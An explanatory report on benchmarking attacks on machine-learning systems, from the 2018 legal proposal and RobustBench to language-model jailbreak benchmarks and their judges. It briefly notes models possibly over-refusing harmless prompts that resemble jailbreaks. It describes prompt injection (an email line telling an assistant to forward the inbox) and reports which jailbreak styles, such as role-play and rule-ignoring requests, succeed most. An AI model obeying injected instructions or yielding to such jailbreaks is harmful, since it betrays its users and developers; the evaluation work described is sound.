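# Public benchmarks for attacks on machine-learning systems, and building those systems so that failures can be investigated

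## What did the 2018 proposal ask of researchers, and why?

*Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues, 2018) called on researchers to invest in transparent benchmarks of attacks and defences, and to design systems with forensics in mind. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and of defences against them. These systems learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, which opens them to attacks that have little in common with ordinary hacking. Researchers had been demonstrating such weaknesses since 2004, but few had asked how the law would treat them. The paper's four authors, one at Microsoft and three at Harvard, took attacks from the research literature and considered how American law might treat each one. They found that in many cases the answer was unclear.

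A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases and a fixed way of scoring them, so that results from different laboratories can be compared. Digital forensics is the practice of recovering and analyzing data from computer systems to establish what happened, carefully enough that the findings can serve as evidence.

### The attacks

An evasion attack alters an input so that a trained model gets it wrong (the 2018 paper calls this a perturbation attack). The standard example is a stop sign altered so that a car's vision system mistakes it for a speed-limit sign. Poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from or retrieves, so that the model later misbehaves. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which researchers added malicious samples to a medical dataset at a rate of 8% and changed the predicted dose of warfarin, an anticoagulant,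 by 75% for half of the patients.

Other attackers want to take something from a model rather than make it fail. In model stealing, an attacker builds a working copy of a model by sending it queries. Researchers copied a credit-risk model on the commercial service BigML this way, using 1,150 queries within ten minutes. In model inversion, an attacker recovers private data that went into a model. With only a person's name and access to a model, researchers reconstructed the person's face well enough for crowd workers to pick them out of a line-up with 95% accuracy.

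Language models brought two kinds of attack that the 2018 paper does not discuss. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model produce something it is trained to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. Prompt injection hides instructions in material that a model reads, to divert it from its user's task. For example, an email might contain a line telling an assistant to forward the rest of the inbox to a stranger. This works because the model receives trusted instructions and untrusted text joined together. The current taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), uses "prompt injection" more broadly, to include some attacks by the user. It calls the hidden-instruction kind "indirect".

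The experiments on warfarin, credit risk and faces were laboratory work from before 2019. In March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues wrote that researchers had demonstrated attacks under real-world conditions and that the attacks were becoming steadily more sophisticated.

### What a court would have to go on

The 2019 taxonomy lists eleven kinds of deliberate attack. Siva Kumar and colleagues judged that seven of them, including evasion, poisoning, stealing and inversion, don't violate any technical rule of access. The attacker sends in a query just as a customer would, without breaking in.

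This fits poorly with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984, the main federal anti-hacking statute in the United States, which depends largely on whether someone entered a computer without authorisation or damaged it. The statute easily covers a person who intercepts a model during download and alters it. It covers poisoning only if a prosecutor can persuade a court that bad training examples are "code" that damaged the model. That argument is weaker still when a system is supposed to learn from whatever people type into it, like Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users corrupted in 2016. Siva Kumar and colleagues asked at what point innocuous inputs become malicious, and when such a system counts as damaged.

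Copyright gives model owners limited protection because it covers code as written but leaves others free to imitate its function, and a reconstructed model is unlikely to share the original's code. The 2018 proposal therefore questioned BigML's claim, made after researchers copied its models, that intellectual-property law would still deter thieves. Trade-secret law might help, but an owner who sues must show reasonable precautions against disclosure, and it is unclear what counts as reasonable.

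The outcome of the paper's main example depends on the same question. The example comes from tort law, which settles who pays when a product injures somebody. A drone's image-recognition system misreads an adversarial input, and the drone crashes and hurts a bystander. Brundage and colleagues had earlier raised the case with military drones in mind. Siva Kumar and colleagues changed it to a consumer drone, of the kind photographers use, to avoid questions of international law.

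To prove negligence, the injured person would have to show that the manufacturer fell below the standard of care, the level of precaution a court expects of a reasonable developer or operator. Even the best image classifiers make some errors on test data, and Gilmer and colleagues had argued in 2018 that adversarial examples will exist as long as classifiers make such errors. A manufacturer who bought the best vision system on the market would therefore still have sold a drone that somebody could attack. Courts look to industry practice to decide whether that is negligent, but the industry had no established practice for protecting against adversarial examples.

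The drone's parts can also come from several suppliers. In what the authors call a common case, the manufacturer takes a model that academic researchers posted in a public repository, ports it to a different software framework and runs it on a commercial cloud. The fault could lie with any of these suppliers, or in the way their parts fit together. The authors could say only that the question of fault would not be settled until such a case came to trial.

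Such trials have been slow to come. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023) reported on a workshop of security specialists, lawyers and officials that Siva Kumar helped to organise. They described a "near total absence" of cybersecurity cases decided on the merits, even for conventional software. Suits tend to fail earlier, over whether the company owed the plaintiff a duty of care, whether a plaintiff can recover a purely financial loss, or, in the federal courts, whether the plaintiff has standing to sue. This supports the 2018 diagnosis, since courts can't develop a standard without reaching the merits. It also weakens the remedy somewhat, because a benchmark can only help in a case that gets that far. A suit over a drone that breaks someone's arm might get further than most data-breach suits, because the harm is bodily and not merely financial.

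### Benchmarks, and a way of ranking threats

In their recommendation on benchmarks, Siva Kumar and colleagues suggested that researchers who propose a new defence should test it with shared tools and report its shortcomings. They named CleverHans, a library of adversarial examples, and IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Outsiders can learn little about a defence if its inventor chose all the attacks it was tested against, whereas a common library at least lets a second team repeat the test. Siva Kumar and colleagues also wanted the community to expand and invest in efforts such as RobustML, a website that catalogues defences. They commended an overview by Ian Goodfellow that ranked defences, because it made progress visible. They expected the results to guide engineers and to "inform the development of appropriate standards of care".

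They did not think benchmarks were enough. An attacker can ignore the attacks that researchers measure and do something cruder, and some hazards involve no attacker. Gilmer and colleagues had pointed out that a stop sign blown down by the wind is a more realistic problem for a driverless car than one that an attacker has subtly altered. In 2023, Musser and colleagues found that research was still heavily concentrated on adversarial examples, often based on the doubtful assumption that an attacker can change individual pixels.

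The paper therefore asks for a framework that ranks threats by risk, and suggests taking inspiration from DREAD, a scheme that Microsoft engineers devised in the early 2000s to decide which software flaws to fix first. The letters stand for damage (how bad the result is), reliability (how consistently the attack works), exploitability (how easily someone can launch it), affected users, and discoverability (how easily an attacker can find it). In the original version an engineer scored each from 1 to 10 and took the average:

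DREAD score = (Da + R + E + A + Di) / 5

DREAD was an unfortunate choice because its average can mislead. One of the two engineers who documented it gave an example in an undated post on Microsoft's site. A well-known nuisance such as pop-up windows, rated 1 for damage and 10 for everything else, scores 8.2. So does a catastrophe that is hard to discover, rated 1 for discoverability and 10 for everything else. He proposed rating each factor on three levels instead of ten. Damage, reliability and affected users would give a severity score out of 5, and exploitability and discoverability would add at most 4 points for urgency. This separates the two cases on severity, where the nuisance gets 3 and the catastrophe 5, but they tie again at 7 out of 9 once the urgency points are added.

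The 2018 paper cites Adam Shostack's 2014 book for DREAD, but Shostack criticised the scheme. In *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, he complained that it adds up numbers without defining their scales, which makes a judgement look like a calculation. The scheme's later history supports his criticism. A university course chapter, *Microsoft DREAD Threat Classification* (2026), lists companies and government organisations among DREAD's current users, but it teaches "reproducibility" for the R, scales that start at 0, and a total instead of an average.

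Discoverability is the least stable of the five, since it can go from 1 to 10 the day someone publishes the flaw. According to Shostack + Friends Blog's *The DREAD Pirates*, Microsoft repeatedly found that its DREAD scores conflicted with its ratings of flaws that outsiders had reported, and switched to a "bug bar", which rates flaws in categories such as "critical" and "important". Siva Kumar and colleagues also moved to a bug bar. Their 2019 taxonomy refers engineers to one that rates machine-learning vulnerabilities alongside traditional ones.

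### Systems that leave evidence

The recommendation on forensics starts from the flat statement that designers were not building machine-learning systems with investigation in mind. Siva Kumar and colleagues asked researchers for four things:

- mechanisms that raise an alert when a system is under attack
- recommendations on what to log
- playbooks, meaning written procedures for responding while an attack is going on
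- a plan for recovering from the attack afterwards

The legal purpose they gave was attribution. Evidence offers clues to who carried out an attack, and a prosecutor needs a defendant.

Conventional security records are a poor substitute, for the same reason that the anti-hacking statute was an awkward fit. An ordinary intruder leaves traces such as failed logins and opened files, but someone who steals a model through its public interface, or submits an altered image, looks like any other customer in an access log. The evidence is in the queries, and if the operator didn't keep them, an investigator has little to examine. Musser and colleagues observed that even with the queries, spotting an attack may take machine-learning expertise that many security teams lack.

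Investigators also have to be able to defend the authenticity of evidence if it is challenged. They do this with a chain of custody, a documented history of who held the evidence and what was done to it. NIST's glossary entry *chain of custody* requires a record of each person who handled the evidence, the date and time it was collected or transferred, and the purpose of the transfer. *Chain of Custody* (2023), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, extends the practice from evidence to systems and data. This extension suits machine learning because the model may itself be the evidence and may have passed through several companies before it failed.

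The 2018 paper covers all this in a single paragraph. It does not settle which events to log, how long to keep the records or who may read them. Access is especially sensitive when the records contain what people typed or photographed. Two of its authors later proposed using logging to make abusive deployments harder. In *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) suggested that vendors build in mandatory features that record how customers use a system and what attacks it faces. The 2018 paper's remaining recommendation, on civil liberties, asks researchers to anticipate how governments might abuse these systems and how people might use attacks to protect themselves. A dissident, for instance, might wear 3D-printed glasses to evade facial recognition.

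### Why one needs the other

The authors list benchmarks and forensics one after the other and do not argue that either depends on the other, but their drone example suggests that they do. If, when the drone went on sale, a public benchmark had shown that most comparable vision systems resisted a certain kind of altered image and this manufacturer's system did not, a court would have a standard to measure the manufacturer against. It would still not know whether the drone crashed because of an altered image, a gust of wind, or a bug introduced when the manufacturer ported the model. Records from the flight could settle that, and might show whose component failed. With the records but no benchmark, the court would know what caused the crash but would have no standard for judging whether a careful manufacturer would have prevented it.

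A benchmark result would not bind the court. Vassilev and colleagues expressly say that their taxonomy establishes no legal standard or defence, and a research group's ranking of technical defences has no greater authority. The benchmark result is evidence of what was feasible at a given date, and the parties would argue over that evidence.

The nature of the flaws is another reason to want both. Removing a weakness from a model may require expensive retraining, may make the model worse at its ordinary work, or may be impossible. Musser and colleagues therefore expected companies to leave systems with known vulnerabilities online more often than they would with conventional software, and to put more effort into limiting the damage. Reasonable care by such a company has to include noticing an attack and responding to it, and the company would use its own records to prove that it did. Some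 companies also retrain their models continually on new data, so a weakness may be gone by the next update. An investigator who arrives a week after the crash could then be testing a different model from the one that flew the drone, unless somebody had kept the old one.

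## What does a benchmark of attacks and defences measure?

A benchmark of attacks and defences measures how often a model still gives the right answer when somebody attacks it under stated rules. If a drone manufacturer told a court that its vision system had scored 70%, the court could not interpret that score without knowing what the attackers could change, which images they started from and how hard they tried. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers, is a good example because its paper, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), gives the reasons for most of the choices behind it.

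### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark starts from a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. On RobustBench's main leaderboard, the attacker wants any wrong answer and knows everything about the model (white-box access). A digital image stores the colour of each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, and the attacker may raise or lower each number by at most 8. Croce and colleagues took this limit from earlier research. The idea is that a change this small should never turn a picture of a deer into a picture of something else.

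The test inputs are the images that the attacks start from. The main leaderboard uses CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories. Other leaderboards use CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, and ImageNet, which has a thousand categories and larger images. The attack set is the list of attacks run against every model.

A benchmark also needs a rule for what counts as a successful attack. On RobustBench an attack succeeds if the altered image stays within the limit and the model puts it in a wrong category, which a program can check by comparing two labels. Success is harder to judge on benchmarks for language models, because someone or something has to decide whether a response is harmful.

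The metric turns successes and failures into a score, and a poor metric can make that score misleading even when the measurements are good. An earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, ran many attacks against many defences and reported average performance over the attacks. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini objected that it should have reported the worst case, since a real attacker will use whichever attack works. He also objected that DEEPSEC allowed excessively large changes to inputs and tested defences under threat models their designers had not trained them for.

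Benchmarks also have rules for submitting results. RobustBench's maintainers ask for a public paper and a copy of the trained model, and they rerun the evaluation themselves. A team that withholds the model can get a temporary listing, marked as unverified.

RobustBench also excludes some kinds of model. Most strong attacks rely on gradients, which measure how the model's error would respond to a small change in each pixel. A designer can make gradients useless without making the model much harder to fool. RobustBench therefore accepts only models that have usable gradients, always give the same answer to the same input, and do not run an optimisation procedure while answering. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that these restrictions may bias the leaderboard, but they accepted that risk because including every defence would have made the measurements unreliable.

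Small departures from the rules change the scores. To save computing time, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) evaluated models on a quarter of the usual test images, and its results were about half a percentage point higher than the official ones. That difference is larger than the gap between fourth and fifth place on the main leaderboard.

### Robust accuracy

RobustBench's metric is robust accuracy. In its exact form, it is the share of test inputs that the model gets right under every change the threat model allows:

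RA = (1/n) × Σ 1[ f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ in Δ ]

Here n is the number of test inputs, xᵢ is one of them, yᵢ is its correct label and f is the model. Δ is the set of allowed changes and δ is any one of them. The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if false. Δ includes making no change, so an image the model gets wrong without any attack counts as a failure.

Nobody can compute this directly for a model of useful size. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 colour numbers, and each can take up to 17 values within the limit, so there are far too many combinations to try. Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, which means no one knows a method that stays fast as the problem grows.

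Benchmarks therefore test only the δ in Δ that their attacks find, instead of every δ in Δ. Any image that passes the full test also passes this easier one, but some images may pass only the easier one, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly. Attack A flips 30 of them to a wrong answer and attack B flips 25, with 15 images flipped by both. Together the attacks flip 30 + 25 − 15 = 40 images, which leaves 50 correct under both attacks and a robust accuracy of 50%. The model would have scored 60% against A alone and 65% against B alone. The average of those two scores, 62.5%, overstates the model's robustness even more than the score against A does. Adding a third attack can lower the robust accuracy by flipping some of the remaining 50 images, but can't raise it.

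Ecosyste.ms' *RobustBench*, a page in an index of open-source software, preserves a tutorial in which the RobustBench team tested a real model on 50 images. The model classified 46 of them correctly. A simple attack reduced its robust accuracy to 58%, a better attack reduced it to 54%, and a third fooled the model on one more image, reducing it to 52%. The same model has a robust accuracy of 59.53% on the leaderboard, even though it faced a stronger set of attacks there, so the 50 images were evidently harder than average. Accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy only for the images tested, and a small sample can give a figure that is too high or too low for images in general.

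Certification proves that no allowed change to a given image can fool the model. The share of images with such a proof is a lower bound on the model's robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues left certification out of the ranking because its bounds are often far too low, especially for models not trained with certification in mind. RobustBench does list a small network whose bounds are close. Its proven robust accuracy is 32.24% and its measured one is 32.64%, so the true figure lies between the two. But the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

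### From attack libraries to a leaderboard

In 2018, Siva Kumar and colleagues recommended two attack libraries, CleverHans and IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. A research team that uses them doesn't have to write its own attack code, but it still has to choose which attacks to run, with what settings and for how long, and a poor choice makes a defence look stronger than it is. The library code can also be flawed. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) reported that library developers frequently rewrite attacks without checking them against the original code, which introduces bugs or quietly weakens the attack. They also found that evaluators did not give attacks consistent computing budgets.

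robust-ml's *Adversarial Example Defenses* describes RobustML as a catalogue of defences "paired with attacks that break them". This format favours adaptive attacks, which someone designs or adjusts for a particular defence. They are the most thorough test available, but they take a lot of expert time. RobustML ran no baseline attack of its own and relied on outsiders to submit evaluations. By the time Croce and colleagues wrote, it was receiving too few to give a full picture of the field. Competitions at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2017 and 2018 did produce rankings, but each ranking was not updated after the contest's deadline.

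RobustBench starts from a static attack, one fixed in advance without regard to the defence being tested. Its standard evaluation, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence. Three use the model's gradients and the fourth uses only its outputs. Each attack runs only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks, so an image counts as correct in the final score only if the model withstands all four. AutoAttack needs no manual tuning, which removes one common reason that defences look stronger than they are.

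AutoAttack produced lower scores than almost all the original papers had reported, in some cases much lower. The choice of attack still makes a large difference. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that one training method scored 51.31% against a single standard attack and 42.43% against AutoAttack.

AutoAttack's result is an upper bound, so RobustBench invites outsiders to submit adaptive evaluations and lists the best known figure beside AutoAttack's. The software also warns users when the attack that sees only outputs does noticeably better than those that use gradients. This should not happen if the gradients are sound, because the gradient attacks have more information. Croce and colleagues added the warning after examining the defence k-Winners-Take-All, whose inventors had reported 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and a simple adaptive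 attack to 7.40%.

The copy of the main leaderboard from April 2026 includes these entries:

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Robust accuracy, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues (first place) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse (second place) | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Stable Neural ODE | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
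| Ordinary model, no defence | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

MeanSparse would rank first on AutoAttack's figures alone, but an additional adaptive attack, aimed at its design, lowered its score by two points and moved it to second. Readers who use the leaderboard as evidence should therefore check how much outside scrutiny an entry has had, since a model that nobody has attacked adaptively keeps its AutoAttack score.

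The leaderboard held more than 120 evaluations when Croce and colleagues described it, and more than 80 of the models were available in an open library, the Model Zoo. The library mainly made it easier to build on robust models, but it also improved the testing of attacks. Researchers had been testing new attacks on the same two well-known defences. On one of them, the best and second-best attacks differed by only 0.03 percentage points, too little to tell a good new attack from one that happened to suit that model.

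The best scores on RobustBench have risen slowly. RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, a copy of the site from late 2020, shows a best score of 65.87%. By April 2026 the best was 73.71%, a gain of about eight points in more than five years, and training the winning model took 300 million extra synthetic images. On CIFAR-100, the best score that month was 42.66%. Even the leading models therefore misclassify a large share of images after changes that a person would hardly notice.

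The site is still online but shows little sign of new work. In April 2026, none of the 99 entries on the main leaderboard had a publication date after 2024. Ecosyste.ms recorded the last code change on 31 March 2025 and a new release of the software package on 11 April, with nothing further by that September. But researchers continue to rely on the method. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls AutoAttack the most reliable evaluation to date, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used RobustBench's rankings in June 2026, with the same model in first place.

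### Is AutoAttack too easy to spot?

Lorenz, Harder and colleagues objected to AutoAttack within a year of the leaderboard's launch. In *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021), they built a detector that rejects altered images instead of trying to classify them correctly. AutoAttack's changes look like faint random noise, but a Fourier transform, which breaks an image down into coarse and fine patterns, reveals a regular mark that a simple classifier can learn to recognise. At the standard limit of 8 steps, the detector caught every attacked CIFAR-10 image and 99.3% of those from ImageNet.

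In a follow-up, *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) concluded that the standard setting is unrealistically strong. They argued that such a benchmark could hold back defences that would be useful in practice. They also doubted that results on tiny images carry over to larger ones, because AutoAttack's changes to images became easier to detect as the resolution rose.

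The detection figures are impressive, but they leave out false alarms. For ImageNet, the 2021 paper reports an F1 score of 87.1%, a measure that accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms. If the test set held equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the detector must have rejected about 29 in every 100 clean images. The detector also performed worse when the attacker's changes were smaller. With a limit of 1 step instead of 8, AutoAttack still fooled an undefended ImageNet model 99.9% of the time, and 43.6% of the attacked images got past the detector.

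In the follow-up's own comparison, the same kind of detector that stopped AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 missed 53% of the images from DeepFool, an older attack that looks for the smallest change that will fool the model. An attacker who knew about the detector would pick DeepFool. Under RobustBench's worst-case rule, a model with this detector would therefore fail on at least half of the images, which gives little reason to replace robust accuracy with detection. None of the attacks in either paper took the detector into account, so even the 53% only estimates what a static attacker could do.

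The criticism is right on a narrower point. RobustBench's threat model limits the size of a change but gives the attacker no reason to be inconspicuous within that limit. One of AutoAttack's four components searches for small changes, and the 2021 detector could barely detect the inputs it produced, but AutoAttack uses that component only when the two before it have failed. If a person or program screens a system's inputs, a benchmark should make avoiding detection part of the attacker's goal.

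*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) left AutoAttack out of its main comparison of image classifiers because the attack pushed nearly every model without special training below 10% accuracy, too low to rank them usefully. It used two weaker attacks instead and reported AutoAttack separately. The weaker attacks are reasonable for comparing ordinary models with one another, but they would be a poor basis for telling a customer that one of those models was secure.

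### Do real attackers behave like this?

A broader objection is that benchmarked attacks have little in common with what attackers do. Gilmer and colleagues made an early version of this objection in 2018 with their example of a fallen stop sign. Apruzzese and colleagues later made it in a paper titled *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. Computing gradients directly requires access to the model's internals, and most people who want to misuse a product have only its public interface.

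In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry, asking who outside the company could access the training data and the model's inputs and outputs. They compared the answers with what academic papers assume about six kinds of attack, including evasion, poisoning and model stealing.

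All six were possible in practice, but the papers tended to assume that attackers had more access than they usually do. Poisoning research assumed that an outsider could alter more of the training data than companies usually allow. Research on evasion and model stealing through a public interface assumed more queries than an outsider could usually send. Some attacks in the literature need very little access, however, so Grosse and colleagues did not conclude that companies were safe.

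The survey has its own limits. The respondents were unpaid volunteers whom the researchers found through personal contacts, social media and online communities. Their answers describe what outsiders could reach, not what attackers have tried. An employee or supplier may have far more access than the public.

How much the objection damages a benchmark depends on which part of the threat model is unrealistic. Assuming the attacker knows too much is a fairly safe mistake. If no allowed change can fool the model, access to its internals doesn't help the attacker. The model's true robust accuracy against a well-informed attacker is therefore a minimum for its accuracy against a less informed one who can make the same changes. A manufacturer with a low score could still argue in court, with some support from Grosse and colleagues, that nobody outside the laboratory had that kind of access.

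A mistake about what the attacker can change is more serious, because the score then doesn't measure resistance to the attack that matters. A sticker on a road sign alters a few pixels by far more than 8 steps and leaves the rest unchanged. This is outside RobustBench's main threat model, so a model could score well on the benchmark and still misread the sign. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that resistance to small changes is necessary but not sufficient, and warn that a good score does not guarantee safety in a real deployment. They name stickers of this kind as a candidate for a later leaderboard. They defend the research partly by pointing to its uses outside security, such as making models easier to interpret.

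They also added leaderboards for common corruptions such as fog, where there is no attacker and the score is an average. Training a model to resist attacks also helps with these corruptions on average, but there are exceptions. In the tutorial, an ordinary model classified 74.4% of images correctly in the thickest simulated fog, while three models trained to resist attacks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. A drone manufacturer that chose one of those three for its robust accuracy would get a system that performs worse in thick fog than the ordinary model.

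## How robust are language models and agents on current benchmarks?

Language models differ widely in how well they resist attack. In July 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reported hundreds of reusable jailbreaks for two of four companies' flagship models and none for the other two. Any one model's failure rate is harder to measure, because measurements rely on automated judges (models or programs that decide whether a response counts as harmful), which are often wrong.

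### Why success rates don't compare

Three benchmarks from 2024 shaped the ones in use now. HarmBench, by Mazeika and colleagues, gave researchers a common framework for comparing automated attacks and a specialised classifier for judging whether they worked. JailbreakBench, by Chao and colleagues, set a standard list of harmful requests and standard threat models, and required submitters to publish their attack prompts. StrongREJECT, by Souly and colleagues, argued that yes-or-no scoring makes attacks look more effective than they are, because a model can avoid refusing and still say little of use to an attacker. It therefore scored how specific and convincing each response was, as well as whether the model refused.

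Each benchmark has its own requests, models and judge, and studies of jailbreaks do not agree on what counts as success. Suppose an attack gets a model to answer 40 of 100 harmful requests without an explicit refusal. In 25 of those answers the model makes a real attempt at the request, and ten contain what the attacker wanted. The attack success rate, the share of attempts judged to have achieved their aim, is 40%, 25% or 10%, depending on the definition. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) found all three definitions in the literature and gave this as one reason some published rates could not be reproduced.

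Published attack success rates can be reproduced fairly well when a second team closely copies the original conditions. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rebuild 30 published attacks and ran each with the model, requests and, where practical, the judge from its original paper. The reproduced success rates were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones. Individual differences ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 points above it, with a mean absolute difference of 5.7 points.

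The average is also slightly inflated, because the team tried again to rebuild any attack that fell more than 10 points short but had no similar step for results that came out too high. On the six attacks with the largest shortfalls, the extra work narrowed the gap by 8.6 points on average. Without it, the overall average would have been below zero.

Access to the original code mattered more. On five of the attacks, the agents averaged a success rate of 86.3% with the code and 66.5% with only the paper, while the published average was 77.0%. A gap of five or ten points between two published attacks may therefore come from details of the software rather than from the attacks.

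### The MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons, an industry consortium that maintains benchmarks, published version 1.0 of its jailbreak benchmark in October 2026. The benchmark covers eight open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. MLCommons picked them by download count, with at most one model per vendor in each of two size classes. It left out closed models such as Claude and GPT-5.6 for now, partly because their terms of service may prohibit this kind of testing.

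The benchmark starts from 264 seed prompts, which are harmful requests in plain language, 24 for each of 11 hazards. Each model receives every seed prompt unchanged, then versions rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. MLCommons keeps the exact attacks secret. It ran twelve but dropped one from the results because the judge could not handle it. The attacker has black-box access and sends a single text message, so the results don't cover long conversations, images or agents.

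Because each model faces the same requests with and without an attack, MLCommons can separate the effect of the jailbreak from the model's ordinary behaviour. Its measure is the Resilience Gap:

RG = share of safe responses without attack − share of safe responses under attack

A model that gives unsafe responses to 20% of requests with or without an attack has the same attack success rate as one whose unsafe responses rise from 2% to 20% under attack. The gap is zero for the first model and 18 percentage points for the second. The first has weak safeguards that jailbreaks do not weaken further, while the second has good safeguards that jailbreaks bypass.

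Over all eight models, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a Resilience Gap of 7.57 points. The results by hazard were:

| Hazard | Resilience Gap (points) | Unsafe without attack | Unsafe under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 15.11 | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 14.20 | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Non-violent crimes | 11.59 | 8.85% | 20.45% |
| Sex-related crimes | 9.58 | 7.29% | 16.87% |
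| Child sexual exploitation | 9.57 | 5.21% | 14.78% |
| Intellectual property | 8.60 | 14.06% | 22.66% |
| Defamation | 8.29 | 11.46% | 19.74% |
| Hate | 4.08 | 17.71% | 21.79% |
| Privacy | 2.89 | 17.71% | 20.60% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 1.99 | 14.06% | 16.05% |
| Sexual content | −2.64 | 20.31% | 17.67% |

Without an attack, the models handled some hazards far more safely than others. The jailbreaks removed most of that difference. Results with and without jailbreaks differ most for violent crimes and weapons, which the models had refused most reliably. However, the figures without an attack come from small samples. Eight models each answered 24 seeds per hazard, so the 1.56% for violent crimes is three of 192 responses.

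Success rates also varied by type of attack. Role-play and template attacks drew unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and attacks that wrap the request in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. Attacks that encode or distort the wording, or tell the model to ignore its rules, succeeded 12.0% to 14.9% of the time.

Few of the models had a gap close to the 7.57-point average. The three smaller ones averaged about 21 points. If every model counts equally, the five larger ones must have averaged roughly zero. One of them, GPT-OSS 120B, had a gap of 3.3 points. Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it.

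Maple and colleagues offer several explanations for the negative gaps. The models may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused, they may have failed to understand the disguised requests, or the judge may have failed to understand disguised answers. Only the first would be robustness, and even that could make a model less useful if it also refuses harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. The results don't show which explanation is correct.

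The choice of seed prompts may also have contributed. MLCommons tested its candidate prompts on twelve models and kept only those for which the automated judge labelled at least two responses unsafe. Some of those labels were probably wrong, so the procedure favours prompts that trigger false alarms even without an attack. That would raise the unsafe rate without attack and shrink the gap.

MLCommons may also have put the smaller models at a disadvantage by tuning its attacks on three models, two of them small. One of the three, Qwen 2.5 7B, was then one of the eight models tested. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated Qwen's gap, and they call the difference between small and large models preliminary.

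### Testing the judge

The MLCommons judge combines several language models. It first checks for a refusal and decodes any disguised text. It then gives the response two scores from 0 to 2, one for whether the response treats the harmful act as acceptable and one for how much practical help it gives. For most hazards, a response that scores 2 on either scale counts as unsafe.

To measure the judge's errors, MLCommons had people label 859 responses to attacked prompts. The judge missed 16.4% of the responses that people had labelled unsafe and flagged as unsafe 37.9% of those they had labelled safe. Simple algebra shows that the 37.9% rate cannot hold for the benchmark itself.

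Let p be the true share of unsafe responses, m the share of unsafe responses that the judge misses, and f the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. The judge's flags consist of the unsafe responses it catches and the safe ones it gets wrong, so the share of all responses that it flags is:

q = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f = f + p(1 − m − f)

With m = 0.164 and f = 0.379, this becomes:

q = 0.379 + 0.457p

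Even if every response had been safe, the judge would have flagged 37.9% of them. It flagged only 18.65% under attack and 11.08% without an attack. Solving for the true share of unsafe responses therefore gives impossible values of −42% and −59%.

The judge's error rates on the benchmark must therefore differ from those on the labelled set. If the judge flags unsafe responses at least as often as safe ones, f can't be larger than q, so the false-alarm rate is at most 18.65% under attack, less than half the measured figure, and at most 11.08% without attack.

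The most likely reason is that the labelled responses were a different mixture. They came from 12 models and only 15 seeds, and did not cover two of the benchmark's attacks. A plain refusal is probably easier to judge than a half-compliant answer, so a set with fewer refusals would produce more false alarms. Maple and colleagues found that the labels varied more with the model that wrote the response than with the person who labelled it.

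Errors in the human labels may also have contributed to the contradiction. Nine reviewers agreed closely on whether each of the first 40 responses was unsafe, with a reliability score of 0.88, but only one person labelled each of the rest. The contradiction would disappear if 37.9% were the share of flagged responses that were safe, but Maple and colleagues twice describe it as the share of safe responses that the judge flagged.

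This means that nobody can correct the published absolute scores. Suppose the judge misses 16.4% of unsafe responses. The true unsafe rate under attack could then be anywhere from zero, if every flag was a false alarm, to 22.3%, if none was. This evidence does not support a developer telling customers that its model is "81% safe under attack".

Relative scores do better if the judge makes the same errors in both conditions. Subtracting one flagged share from the other gives:

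q₂ − q₁ = (p₂ − p₁)(1 − m − f)

The measured gap then has the right sign but is smaller than the true one. However, the judge's error rates probably differ between the two conditions, because Maple and colleagues say that responses to jailbreaks are harder to judge than responses to plain requests. Suppose that models gave unsafe responses 5% of the time in both conditions and the judge caught 80% of them. If the judge's false-alarm rate rose from 7.5% without attack to 15.4% under attack, the published result would appear even though the jailbreaks had no effect. This is an extreme case, but the published error rates don't rule it out.

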